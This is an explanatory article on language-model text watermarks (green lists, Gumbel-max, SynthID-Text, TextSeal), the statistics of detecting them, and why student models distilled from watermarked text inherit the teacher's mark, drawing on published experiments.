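# Watermarks and model fingerprints inherited by language models trained on generated text

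## Watermarks, distillation and statistical tests in brief

A language model trained on another model's text picks up statistical traces of that model, and a tester can often find them by examining the new model without its training data. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed this for text that carries a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. They found the same task difficult for unmarked text in the most realistic settings.

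### Teachers and students

The model that writes the text is the *teacher*, the model that learns from it is the *student*, and the process is *distillation*. In one version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders rarely get those probabilities from a commercial model, so they train on the text it produces.

Developers train on generated text mainly because it is cheaper. Human-written training examples need expert planning and costly annotation, while an existing chatbot can produce thousands of them. A Reuters review of Chinese papers, patents and company records, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750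 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Some student models also learn from a teacher by accident, because crowdworkers who are supposed to do a task themselves sometimes give it to ChatGPT, as Sander and colleagues note.

Distillation is not illegal, and the large laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes are about companies distilling a rival's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the three companies from network addresses, request metadata and similar records, which outsiders don't have. A tester can, however, look for a signature in the student model after its release, regardless of who bought the text or which account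 they used.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The random draw is called *sampling*.

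A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. As Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, lays out the procedure, temperature enters where scores become probabilities. If token *v* has score ℓ(*v*) and the temperature is θ, its probability is

p(*v*) = exp(ℓ(*v*)/θ) / Σ exp(ℓ(*u*)/θ),

where the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Take the sentence opening "The weather today was cold and", and suppose for simplicity that only three words can follow.

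| Temperature | grey | overcast | windy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

The last column gives the *entropy*, which measures how much choice there is at a step. Its formula is H = −Σ p(*v*) log₂ p(*v*). Two equally likely words give one bit. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the random draw hardly affects which word is chosen.

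The weather sentence comes from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which compares it with "2 + 2 =". The sum has only one sensible continuation, so a watermark cannot influence the choice. After "cold and", it can determine whether the next word is "grey" or "overcast" without readers noticing. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *TextSeal* for one family of watermarks, where the guaranteed minimum of the expected detection score rises in proportion to the entropy of the text.

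Entropy is spread very unevenly across the step-by-step reasoning that current models write before they answer, because most tokens are almost fully determined by the preceding text. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites work in which high-entropy tokens make up about a fifth of the text and are mostly connectives such as "wait" and "thus". A long proof may therefore have much less room for a watermark than its length suggests.

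### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer trains a model that already handles language on prompts paired with good answers, which in distillation come from the teacher. At each position in an answer, the student computes probabilities for the next token, and the training software changes the weights slightly to make the token the teacher produced more probable.

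The student trains on the teacher's text, not on its probabilities. If the teacher gave "overcast" a 30% chance and then sampled it, the student learns from a text that contains "overcast". Over many examples, the student's probabilities drift towards the frequencies in the teacher's text, including regularities that the developer neither wanted nor knew about.

Adjusting every weight in a model takes a lot of computation. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might learn two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two tables have 131,072 trainable numbers in total, under 1% of the full table. The student can still learn a task this way, but it has less freedom to pick up everything else in the text.

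### Telling a trace from luck

Sampling is random, so a student that was never trained on the teacher's text will sometimes seem to match it. Testers therefore start with a *null hypothesis*, the default explanation that they try to rule out. For an inherited watermark, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model had no exposure to the marked text.

Someone who suspects that a coin favours heads can test the null hypothesis that it is fair. If the coin is fair, 100 flips will produce at least 60 heads in 2.8% of such runs. So if it lands heads 60 times, the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is 0.028. This suggests that the coin is biased but is not strong evidence. If it instead lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, the share of heads is the same, but the p-value drops to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in seven billion.

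In a watermark test, "heads" means a token that the secret key favours. Some schemes favour a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, so chance alone produces heads 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the same binomial formula applies. Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens per suspect model because a trace far too faint to detect in a paragraph can be overwhelming in a million tokens.

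The tester must also choose a cut-off for calling a coin biased. Suppose it is 63 heads in 100 flips. A fair coin reaches that 0.6% of the time, which is the *false positive rate*. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time reaches it in only about 31% of runs, which is the *true positive rate*, so the test usually fails to detect the bias. With 1,000 flips and a cut-off of 538 heads, the false positive rate is still below 1% and the true positive rate is more than 99.9%.

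A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, and vice versa. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its test, which reads only a suspect model's text, detected 79% of distilled students at a false positive rate of 0.1%, in the easiest of three watermark settings. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives a similar figure, about 80% at a target false positive rate of 1%, for the different task of deciding whether a 200-token passage is watermarked. The test in *Watermark Basins* instead checks whether a model learned from watermarked text, and it can use as much of that model's output as the researchers' budget allows.

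A p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, though people often read it that way. Suppose ten of 1,000 coins are crooked, and each coin is flipped 100 times with the cut-off at 63. The test flags about three crooked coins and about six fair ones, so two thirds of the flagged coins are fair even though the false positive rate is 0.6%. Scale makes this worse. Fernandez calculates that on a platform receiving billions of images a day, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false alarms daily.

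The calculation also assumes that each flip adds new information. If a tester copies the same 100 flips into the record ten times, 60 heads become 600 out of 1,000, and the p-value falls from 0.028 to one in seven billion with no new evidence. Language models often repeat themselves, so this mistake is easy to make with text.

### Where the word "radioactive" comes from

Researchers call training text *radioactive* if it leaves a detectable trace in a model that learns from it. The term began with images. In *Radioactive data* (2020), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues wanted to show that an image classifier had learned from a particular collection of pictures. Ordinary image watermarks did not work for this, because a classifier learns only details that help it sort the pictures, so they needed a mark that would help with the sorting.

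A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, which define a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For every class, such as "cat", the classifier also learns a direction in that space, and it labels a picture by the direction that best fits its features. Sablayrolles and colleagues picked a secret random direction for each class and shifted the features of its pictures in that direction by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to see. They called the altered pictures "isotopes", after the radioactive tracers that doctors use. Because the features of all the marked cat pictures shift the same way, training tilts the learned cat direction towards the secret one.

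The test measures that tilt. A classifier that was not trained on the marked pictures has no relation to the secret directions, and in a space of many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. An exact p-value for each class can therefore be calculated from the mathematics of random directions. The team combined the p-values of all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard picture collection, so that a slight tilt in each could add up.

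When only 1% of the training pictures were marked, the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁴ for a network trained from scratch, and the network's accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points. The test also found the trace in networks with a different design from the one used to make the marks. On two public networks trained without marked data, it gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, which are not significant, as expected. The team also trained a second network on the output probabilities of a network trained on marked pictures, and the test found the trace with p below 10⁻³ once 2% of the original pictures were marked.

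The method needed marks on about 20% of the pictures when the testers could see only a classifier's decision scores, not its weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the developer would take no countermeasures, and conceded that a statistical analysis of the features would probably expose the secret directions.

Text turned out to need less special design. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a text watermark is a pattern in those tokens, so a student trained on watermarked text can also learn the watermark. Sander and colleagues found that watermarks others had designed for spotting machine-written text were radioactive as a side effect. *MARCO* (2026) has since applied the idea to protein design, and *SERUM* (2026) has applied it to image generators. In the *SERUM* experiments on one image model, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 77% after full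 fine-tuning but only 52% after LoRA.

### Planned marks and unplanned fingerprints

A watermark is a signal deliberately added to text. AI companies now use watermarks commercially, largely because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models, and OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* in October.

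A *fingerprint* consists of a model's unplanned habits of wording and sentence structure. Anthropic acknowledges that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and often deny one thing in order to assert another. Readers notice a few such habits, but a classifier, here a program trained on samples to tell one model's writing from another's, can detect many more.

Anyone with the watermark key knows how often favoured tokens would appear by chance, so the p-value follows from the watermark's design, as it does for the coin. No such calculation exists for a fingerprint, so researchers have to measure a classifier's error rates on sample texts, and those rates hold only for text that resembles the samples. Fernandez describes an image detector that did no better than guessing once the generated pictures were compressed as JPEGs. Every natural picture in its training set had been a JPEG, and the detector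 had apparently learned to recognise the file format.

Watermarks and fingerprints also support different conclusions. A very small p-value in a sound watermark test is strong evidence that the student was trained on text produced under the tested key, though perhaps through intermediaries and without the developer's knowledge. A matching fingerprint shows only that two models write alike. The student may have learned from the suspected teacher, or both may have learned from the same books or a third model. However, fingerprints need no preparation. A watermark can identify students only if the teacher's owner marked the text before releasing it, while every model has writing habits, including models released before anyone thought of watermarking their output.

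## How a text watermark biases the choice of words

A text watermark changes only the last step of generation, when one token is drawn from the probabilities the model has computed, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides such a scheme into three parts. A seed generator produces a random-looking number at every step, a sampling rule uses that number to pick the token, and a scoring function later checks how well the tokens of a text agree with the numbers. The best-known schemes generate their seeds in much the same way but differ in how they sample and score.

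### The key and the window

The software makes a seed by running the last few tokens, called the *watermark window*, and a long secret number, called the *key*, through a hash function. A hash function always returns the same output for the same input, but without the key nobody can tell these outputs from random numbers. Anyone who has the key can recompute the seeds from the finished text without running the model.

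The window's length, *k*, is a compromise. The experiments in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) used *k* = 1, so each seed depended only on the previous token. Such a short window makes the hidden rules easier to steal, because an attacker who can query the detector could tabulate which tokens the watermark favours after each common word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *k* = 1 gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, while *k* = 4 gives about 3 × 10²³ combinations of window and next token, far too many to tabulate.

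However, a long window makes the watermark more fragile. If an editor changes one word, the seeds for the next *k* tokens change, and those tokens match the key only by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a window of two or three tokens for their basic scheme, and Dathathri and colleagues used four.

### Green lists

The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the easiest to follow. At each step, the software

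1. hashes the window with the key to get a seed,
2. uses the seed to put a random share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list",
3. adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and
4. turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Scores enter the probability formula through an exponential, so adding δ multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ. If the green tokens together had probability *G* before, then at temperature 1 they now have

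*G*′ = *G* e^δ / (1 − *G* + *G* e^δ).

With γ = 0.25, the green list is a random quarter of the vocabulary and holds 25% of the probability on average. With δ = 3, e^δ is about 20.1. If *G* is exactly 0.25, the formula gives 5.02/5.77, so the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 87%. In the weather sentence, if "overcast" is green and both "grey" and "windy" are red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 30% to 90%.

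To detect the mark, the tester rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. An unmarked text of *T* tokens should have about γ*T* green ones. The test measures how far the actual count *g* exceeds this, in standard deviations:

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

For 60 green tokens in 100, z is (60 − 25)/√18.75, or about 8.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unmarked texts. For a z of 8.1, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the exact binomial formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. The approximation is crude this far from the average, so the very small p-values it gives can be inaccurate.

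Real text rarely reaches the 87%, because often only one token fits. A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues rejected it because it could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". Adding δ mostly avoids this problem. With δ = 3, a red token that originally had a 99.9% probability still appears 98% of the time, even if every alternative is green.

The team also proved a lower limit on the expected share of green tokens. It depends on a quantity they call *spike entropy*, the sum of p(*v*)/(1 + *c* p(*v*)) over every token *v* in the vocabulary, where the constant *c* depends on γ and δ. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, *c* is about 2.5 and the limit is 0.87 times the average spike entropy. The limit is close to 87% when probability is spread thinly over many tokens, because spike entropy is then close to 1. It falls to the chance level of 25% when a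 single token has all the probability, which gives a spike entropy of 0.29.

In their experiments, OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continued news articles for 200 tokens. With γ = 0.25 and the cut-off at z = 4, the test detected 99.4% of marked texts at δ = 2 but only 72.9% at δ = 1. It flagged none of the roughly 500 human texts at either setting. The marked texts it missed at δ = 2 typically had little entropy. One was a hockey report full of dates and times, and another was an interview that the model reproduced almost word for word from its training data. The interview scored z = −1.13, which means it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

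Repetition can make a detector mistake human text for watermarked text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" by chance, a human article that repeats the name 50 times contains 50 green tokens because of that one assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each combination of window and next token only once.

This may not be enough to make the theoretical p-value reliable, because it depends on the key as well as the counting rule. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that all natural text favours certain phrases, and a particular key may happen to favour them too. For each setting, they tried 50 candidate keys on unmarked text, kept the key whose p-values were closest to the expected spread, and checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

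### Gumbel-max

A green list changes the model's probabilities, so a strong bias toward its words can make the text worse. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson outlined an alternative he had developed while on leave at OpenAI. It keeps the probabilities and replaces only the source of randomness. The engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype at OpenAI, and researchers now call the scheme *Gumbel-max*.

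At each step, the window and key give every token *v* in the vocabulary its own random-looking number R(*v*) between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

R(*v*)^(1/p(*v*)).

Suppose that two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that the key gives them R values of 0.5 and 0.8. The first token scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and the second scores 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57. The watermark selects the second token, although the model gave it a lower probability.

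Over many windows, the first token is still chosen 60% of the time. It is chosen whenever the second token's R is below R₁^(2/3), where R₁ is the first token's R. Because the second token's R is uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability R₁^(2/3) for a given R₁. The average of this probability over all values of R₁ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6.

In the *TextSeal* paper, Sander and colleagues prove the general case by treating −ln R(*v*)/p(*v*) as the time until token *v*'s alarm clock rings. The clocks of likely tokens tend to ring sooner, and the token whose clock rings first is chosen. The chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the combined ringing rate, which here is exactly p(*v*).

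A watermark with this property is *distortion-free*, meaning that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over random keys. But a provider normally uses one key for a long time. Under that key, the same window always gives the same R values, so the provider's text contains fixed preferences after particular windows, and a student model can learn these preferences.

For detection, the tester looks up the R value of each token in the text and computes

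S = −Σ ln(1 − R).

In the example, the winner's R of 0.8 adds 1.61 to the score. In unmarked text, R is unrelated to the chosen token, so each token adds 1 on average. The total for *T* tokens follows a known distribution with mean *T* and standard deviation √*T*. This gives an exact p-value if the R values behave like independent random numbers.

The score grows with entropy because a token chosen from more plausible candidates tends to have a higher R. If two tokens are equally likely, the one with the larger R is chosen, and it adds 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 to the score on average. With four equally likely tokens, the chosen one adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. A chosen token that had a probability of 99% adds only about 1.006, hardly more than the 1 expected by chance. A passage of 100 choices between two equally likely tokens would therefore score about 150 instead of 100, for a p-value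 of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, while a passage of 100 near-certain tokens would score barely above 100.

Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal with Kirchner's prototype. The signal survived small insertions and deletions but not paraphrasing by another AI. Aaronson later wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor.

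Gumbel-max also has the drawback that the same prompt always produces the same answer, because nothing random remains once the key is fixed. The scheme can also make a model repeat itself in a loop. When a window recurs, its R values recur too and favour the same next token, which makes the following window more likely to recur.

### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme described by Dathathri and colleagues, keeps some true randomness by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. The window and key give every token a string of random-looking bits, one for each round. In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In the first round, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The four winners then compete on their second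 bits, the last two on their third, and the final winner becomes the next token.

Suppose that in one round for the weather sentence, only "overcast" has a 1. It wins if it appears in the pair at all, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Under another seed, "overcast" could just as easily be the only word with a 0.

| Next word | Original probability | Only "overcast" has a 1 | Only "overcast" has a 0 | Average of the two |
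|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| windy | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The two cases cancel exactly. The same happens with any pattern of bits and its reverse, since the two are always equally likely. A tournament with two competitors per match is therefore distortion-free. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more competitors per match, which leaves a stronger mark but changes the average probabilities.

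The basic detection score is the average of all the tokens' bits. Unmarked text averages 0.5. For an even choice between two tokens, one round raises the expected value of that round's bit to 0.625. Later rounds add less because each round reduces the randomness left in the choice. For example, if the two tokens' first bits differ, the odds are already 75 to 25 before the second round. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Playing them literally would require drawing over a billion candidates per token, but the software can calculate each round's effect on the probabilities directly, as in the table.

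SynthID-Text keeps a list of the windows it has already used in a response. When one comes up again, it draws the next token without a watermark, which Dathathri and colleagues call *repeated context masking*. With this masking, each complete response, not just each token, keeps its original probability when averaged over random keys. Different responses to the same prompt are still more alike than they would be without the watermark. Keeping the list across several responses reduces this similarity but leaves fewer tokens marked.

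Google tested the scheme on real users by sending a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Over about 20 million marked and unmarked responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Few users rate answers, so this test could miss a small loss of quality. But raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either.

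Researchers disagree about whether SynthID-Text is easier to detect than Gumbel-max. Dathathri and colleagues found that it was, especially at low temperatures. They used a *Bayesian* detector, which learns from marked and unmarked samples to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. Sander and colleagues at Meta used an ordinary significance test and found Gumbel-max easier to detect. Fernandez and colleagues, from the same group, reached a similar result when they had models add a watermark while rewriting existing texts.

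Each company's researchers thus favoured the scheme they were building on, and much of the disagreement may come from the choice of detector. The Meta team rejected the Bayesian detector because it does not guarantee a false positive rate. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base an accusation on a detection. In the team's tests, the detector also became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, though they were working from a published description and could not reproduce Google's results.

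### TextSeal and its second key

Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal to keep the strong signal of Gumbel-max without its repetitiveness. The software has two keys. For each token, it uses the second key with probability α and the first otherwise, then applies the Gumbel-max rule. Both keys are distortion-free, so a random mixture of them is too. Two runs on the same prompt diverge once they use different keys at the same point and those keys lead to different tokens. Switching keys can also break a loop of repeated text.

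The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it computes −ln(1 − R) under both keys and adds the results with weights 1 − α and α. Part of every token's score is therefore noise, which multiplies the signal by √(α² + (1 − α)²) relative to a single key. With α = 0.5, the text must be twice as long for the same confidence. With the default of α = 0.1, it must be only about 22% longer, but the model's answers are less varied than with α = 0.5.

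TextSeal's detector also gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. The tester runs a language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position. In one comparison, the median p-value was about 10⁻⁴·⁸ without this weighting, 10⁻⁶·² when a 0.8-billion-parameter model estimated the entropy, and 10⁻⁸·² when the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the text did.

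Sander and colleagues had people compare 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in five languages. The participants preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and the rest were ties. On those questions, the detector caught 63.3% of marked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Scores on two coding tests fell by one or two points, and in one of them the extra failures came from a missing import line rather than faulty logic. The team attributes the drop to random variation, since changing the random seed or the key moved scores by as much.

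### Watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced in May that Google was bringing SynthID to text. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that by October, Gemini was running the distortion-free version and Google had released the method as open source. Publishing the method does not expose Gemini's mark, because detection still requires Google's key.

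For two years, few companies besides Google watermarked their models' text. This changed on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began requiring providers to mark generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet the requirement, which applies whether or not they sign. About 190 organisations have signed, including Anthropic.

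In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. The company did not give the window length, the number of rounds or any error rates, so outsiders cannot assume that Google's published figures apply to Claude. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, questioned this because a provider could switch on the watermark only for European users. A reader replied that the provider cannot know where a text will end up.

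Anthropic acknowledges that the method has limits. The mark probably survives light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Short passages contain too few choices for reliable detection. Factual passages carry less of the mark because they leave less choice of words. For example, only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code is also marked more sparsely because it usually has to be exact, although comments leave more freedom. Fernandez and colleagues found the same limit when they had models rewrite Python functions that still had to pass their tests.

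How much of a text is marked also depends on what Claude was asked to do. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. A translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. Someone who detects the mark therefore cannot tell whether Claude wrote the text or translated or heavily edited someone else's.

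By November 2026, Anthropic had extended the watermark to several older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a partial exception, because its text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two other sampling settings.

Bergmann (2026) expects text watermarks to spread across the industry (*LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*). OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for its images in May 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*) and set out its plans for text in October.

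Detectors are spreading more slowly than watermarks. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Companies that must check their own Claude output can also apply. Aaronson called Google "stingy" with access to its detector.

Most people still cannot test a text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Providers have a security reason to limit access to detectors: someone with unlimited access could submit many slightly different versions of a text, see which changes lower the score, and learn to remove the mark. But this limit also means that outsiders have to go through Anthropic to look for Claude's watermark in a document or in another model's output.

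## Why a student model learns its teacher's watermark

A student model learns a watermark the same way it learns spelling or grammar: during training, its output shifts towards the token frequencies in its training text. This happens without the key or any indication that the text is watermarked.

### How training copies a skew

Suppose that the weather sentence appears many times in the training text, and that a green list with δ = 3 has raised the share of "overcast" after "cold and" from 30% to 90%. At each position, the standard training loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the student gave to the token that actually came next. If the student still gives "overcast" 30% and all other words together 70%, its average loss at this point is

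−0.9 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.7 = 1.12.

If the student gives "overcast" a probability of 90%, the loss falls to 0.33, its minimum. Training raises the score of "overcast" in proportion to the gap between the word's frequency in the text and the student's current probability for it. The gap starts at 0.6 and shrinks to zero.

Whole sentences rarely recur in training text, but short windows do. "Cold and" appears in weather reports, recipes and novels, and the words that tend to follow it vary with the subject. The green list depends only on the window and the key, so the watermark favours the same words after "cold and" in all of these texts, and these small biases add up.

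### One key is not an average over keys

A student can learn even a distortion-free watermark, because such a watermark preserves the teacher's original probabilities only on average over random keys, and the student normally trains on text generated with one key.

Suppose the teacher gives "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each after "lived in a". Gumbel-max picks the word with the larger R^(1/p), which here is R squared. If the key gives "big" an R of 0.5 and "large" an R of 0.8, the squares are 0.25 and 0.64, so the teacher writes "large". The R values are the same every time this window occurs, so after 1,000 occurrences the training text contains "large" 1,000 times and "big" never. Without a watermark, each word would appear about 500 times.

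Other keys would give other R values:

| Key | R of "big" | R of "large" | Word after this window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | always "large" |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | always "big" |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | always "large" |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | always "big" |

The split is 50 to 50 when averaged over the four keys, but it is 100 to 0 under any one key, and the student learns this 100 to 0 split.

With key A, the watermark picks "large" even when "big" is more likely under the teacher, as long as the probability of "big" is below about 76%. The preference therefore holds in most contexts where both words fit. Other distortion-free schemes weaken this preference but don't remove it. SynthID-Text's tournament usually makes one of the two words much more likely than the other, and TextSeal with α = 0.1 splits them 90 to 10 when its two keys select different words.

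Cryptographers had noticed that a watermark hidden in a single text may be detectable across many. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, observed that Aaronson's scheme appeared to stay hidden only as long as no two outputs shared a substring of a certain length. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, argue that a guarantee for a single response gives "a false sense of security", because people query a model repeatedly. Song and Shahabi were concerned with text quality, but their argument also applies to distillation, where a developer may train on hundreds of thousands of responses.

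### Why windows have to recur

A student can learn the preference after a window only if the window appears in its training text, preferably often. How often it appears depends heavily on *k*. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained students on about 164 million tokens. Their main model, Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives these averages:

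| Window length *k* | Possible windows | Average appearances in 164 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 1.02 billion | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00000000016 |

Real text is much less even than this. Most pairs of tokens never occur, while a pair such as "of the" occurs very often, so a student can still learn some of the watermark at *k* = 2. At *k* = 4, the windows that recur tend to come from stock phrases, such as "at the end of", where the next word is nearly fixed, so the watermark has little influence on it.

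The student also cannot work out the preferences for windows that were not in its training text. A hash function turns even similar inputs into unrelated outputs, so learning that "overcast" is green after "cold and" does not help the student predict its colour after "wet and". Sander and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on radioactivity that a trace can therefore show up only after windows that were in the marked training text. They also found weaker traces with longer windows.

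A hashed watermark is closer to a huge table of arbitrary facts than to grammar, which has rules that carry over to new sentences. The student learns only the entries that come up often enough in its training text.

### What Gu and colleagues tested

Gu and colleagues at Stanford trained student models in two ways. In the first, the student learned to match all of the teacher's watermarked next-token probabilities at each position in ordinary web text, which carried no watermark. This method requires access to those probabilities, and the teacher and student must share a vocabulary.

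In the second method, the student learned only from the teacher's text, as it would if an outsider were distilling the teacher. The teacher wrote 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens, each continuing a 50-token opening from the web, and the student trained on them once. Both methods used about 164 million tokens, with Llama 2 7B as teacher and student.

The team tested green lists with γ = 0.25, Gumbel-max, and a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that uses a token's position instead of a window. That scheme goes through a fixed list of 256 sets of R values in order as the text grows. Each text can start at one of *s* places in the list.

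Each student then wrote 5,000 news passages of 200 tokens by ordinary sampling, with no watermarking software. The table gives the median p-value across passages, which is 0.5 for an unmarked model. The position-based test cannot give a p-value below 10⁻⁴ because it compares each passage with only 10,000 reference scores.

| Watermark | Teacher | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
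|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, *k* = 0, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, *k* = 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, *k* = 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green list, *k* = 0, δ = 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 |
| Green list, *k* = 1, δ = 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-max, *k* = 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max, *k* = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
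| Gumbel-max, *k* = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Position-based, *s* = 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Position-based, *s* = 256 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 | 10⁻⁴ |

With *k* = 0, the same quarter of the vocabulary is green at every position, and the students' watermark matched the teacher's or came close. A longer window weakened the students' watermark but hardly changed the teacher's. A smaller δ also weakened the students' watermark. Gu and colleagues say both changes lower distortion, meaning that the watermark disturbs the text less and is harder to learn.

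Training on text was nearly as good as training on probabilities, and for Gumbel-max it was better. One reason may be that the watermarked probabilities under Gumbel-max are 100% for one token and 0% for the rest, so they contain no more information than the token itself.

Training on watermarked text also helped with the position-based scheme at *s* = 256. The team suggests this is because each watermarked passage uses one starting position throughout, which gives the student a consistent pattern to learn that is absent from human-written web text.

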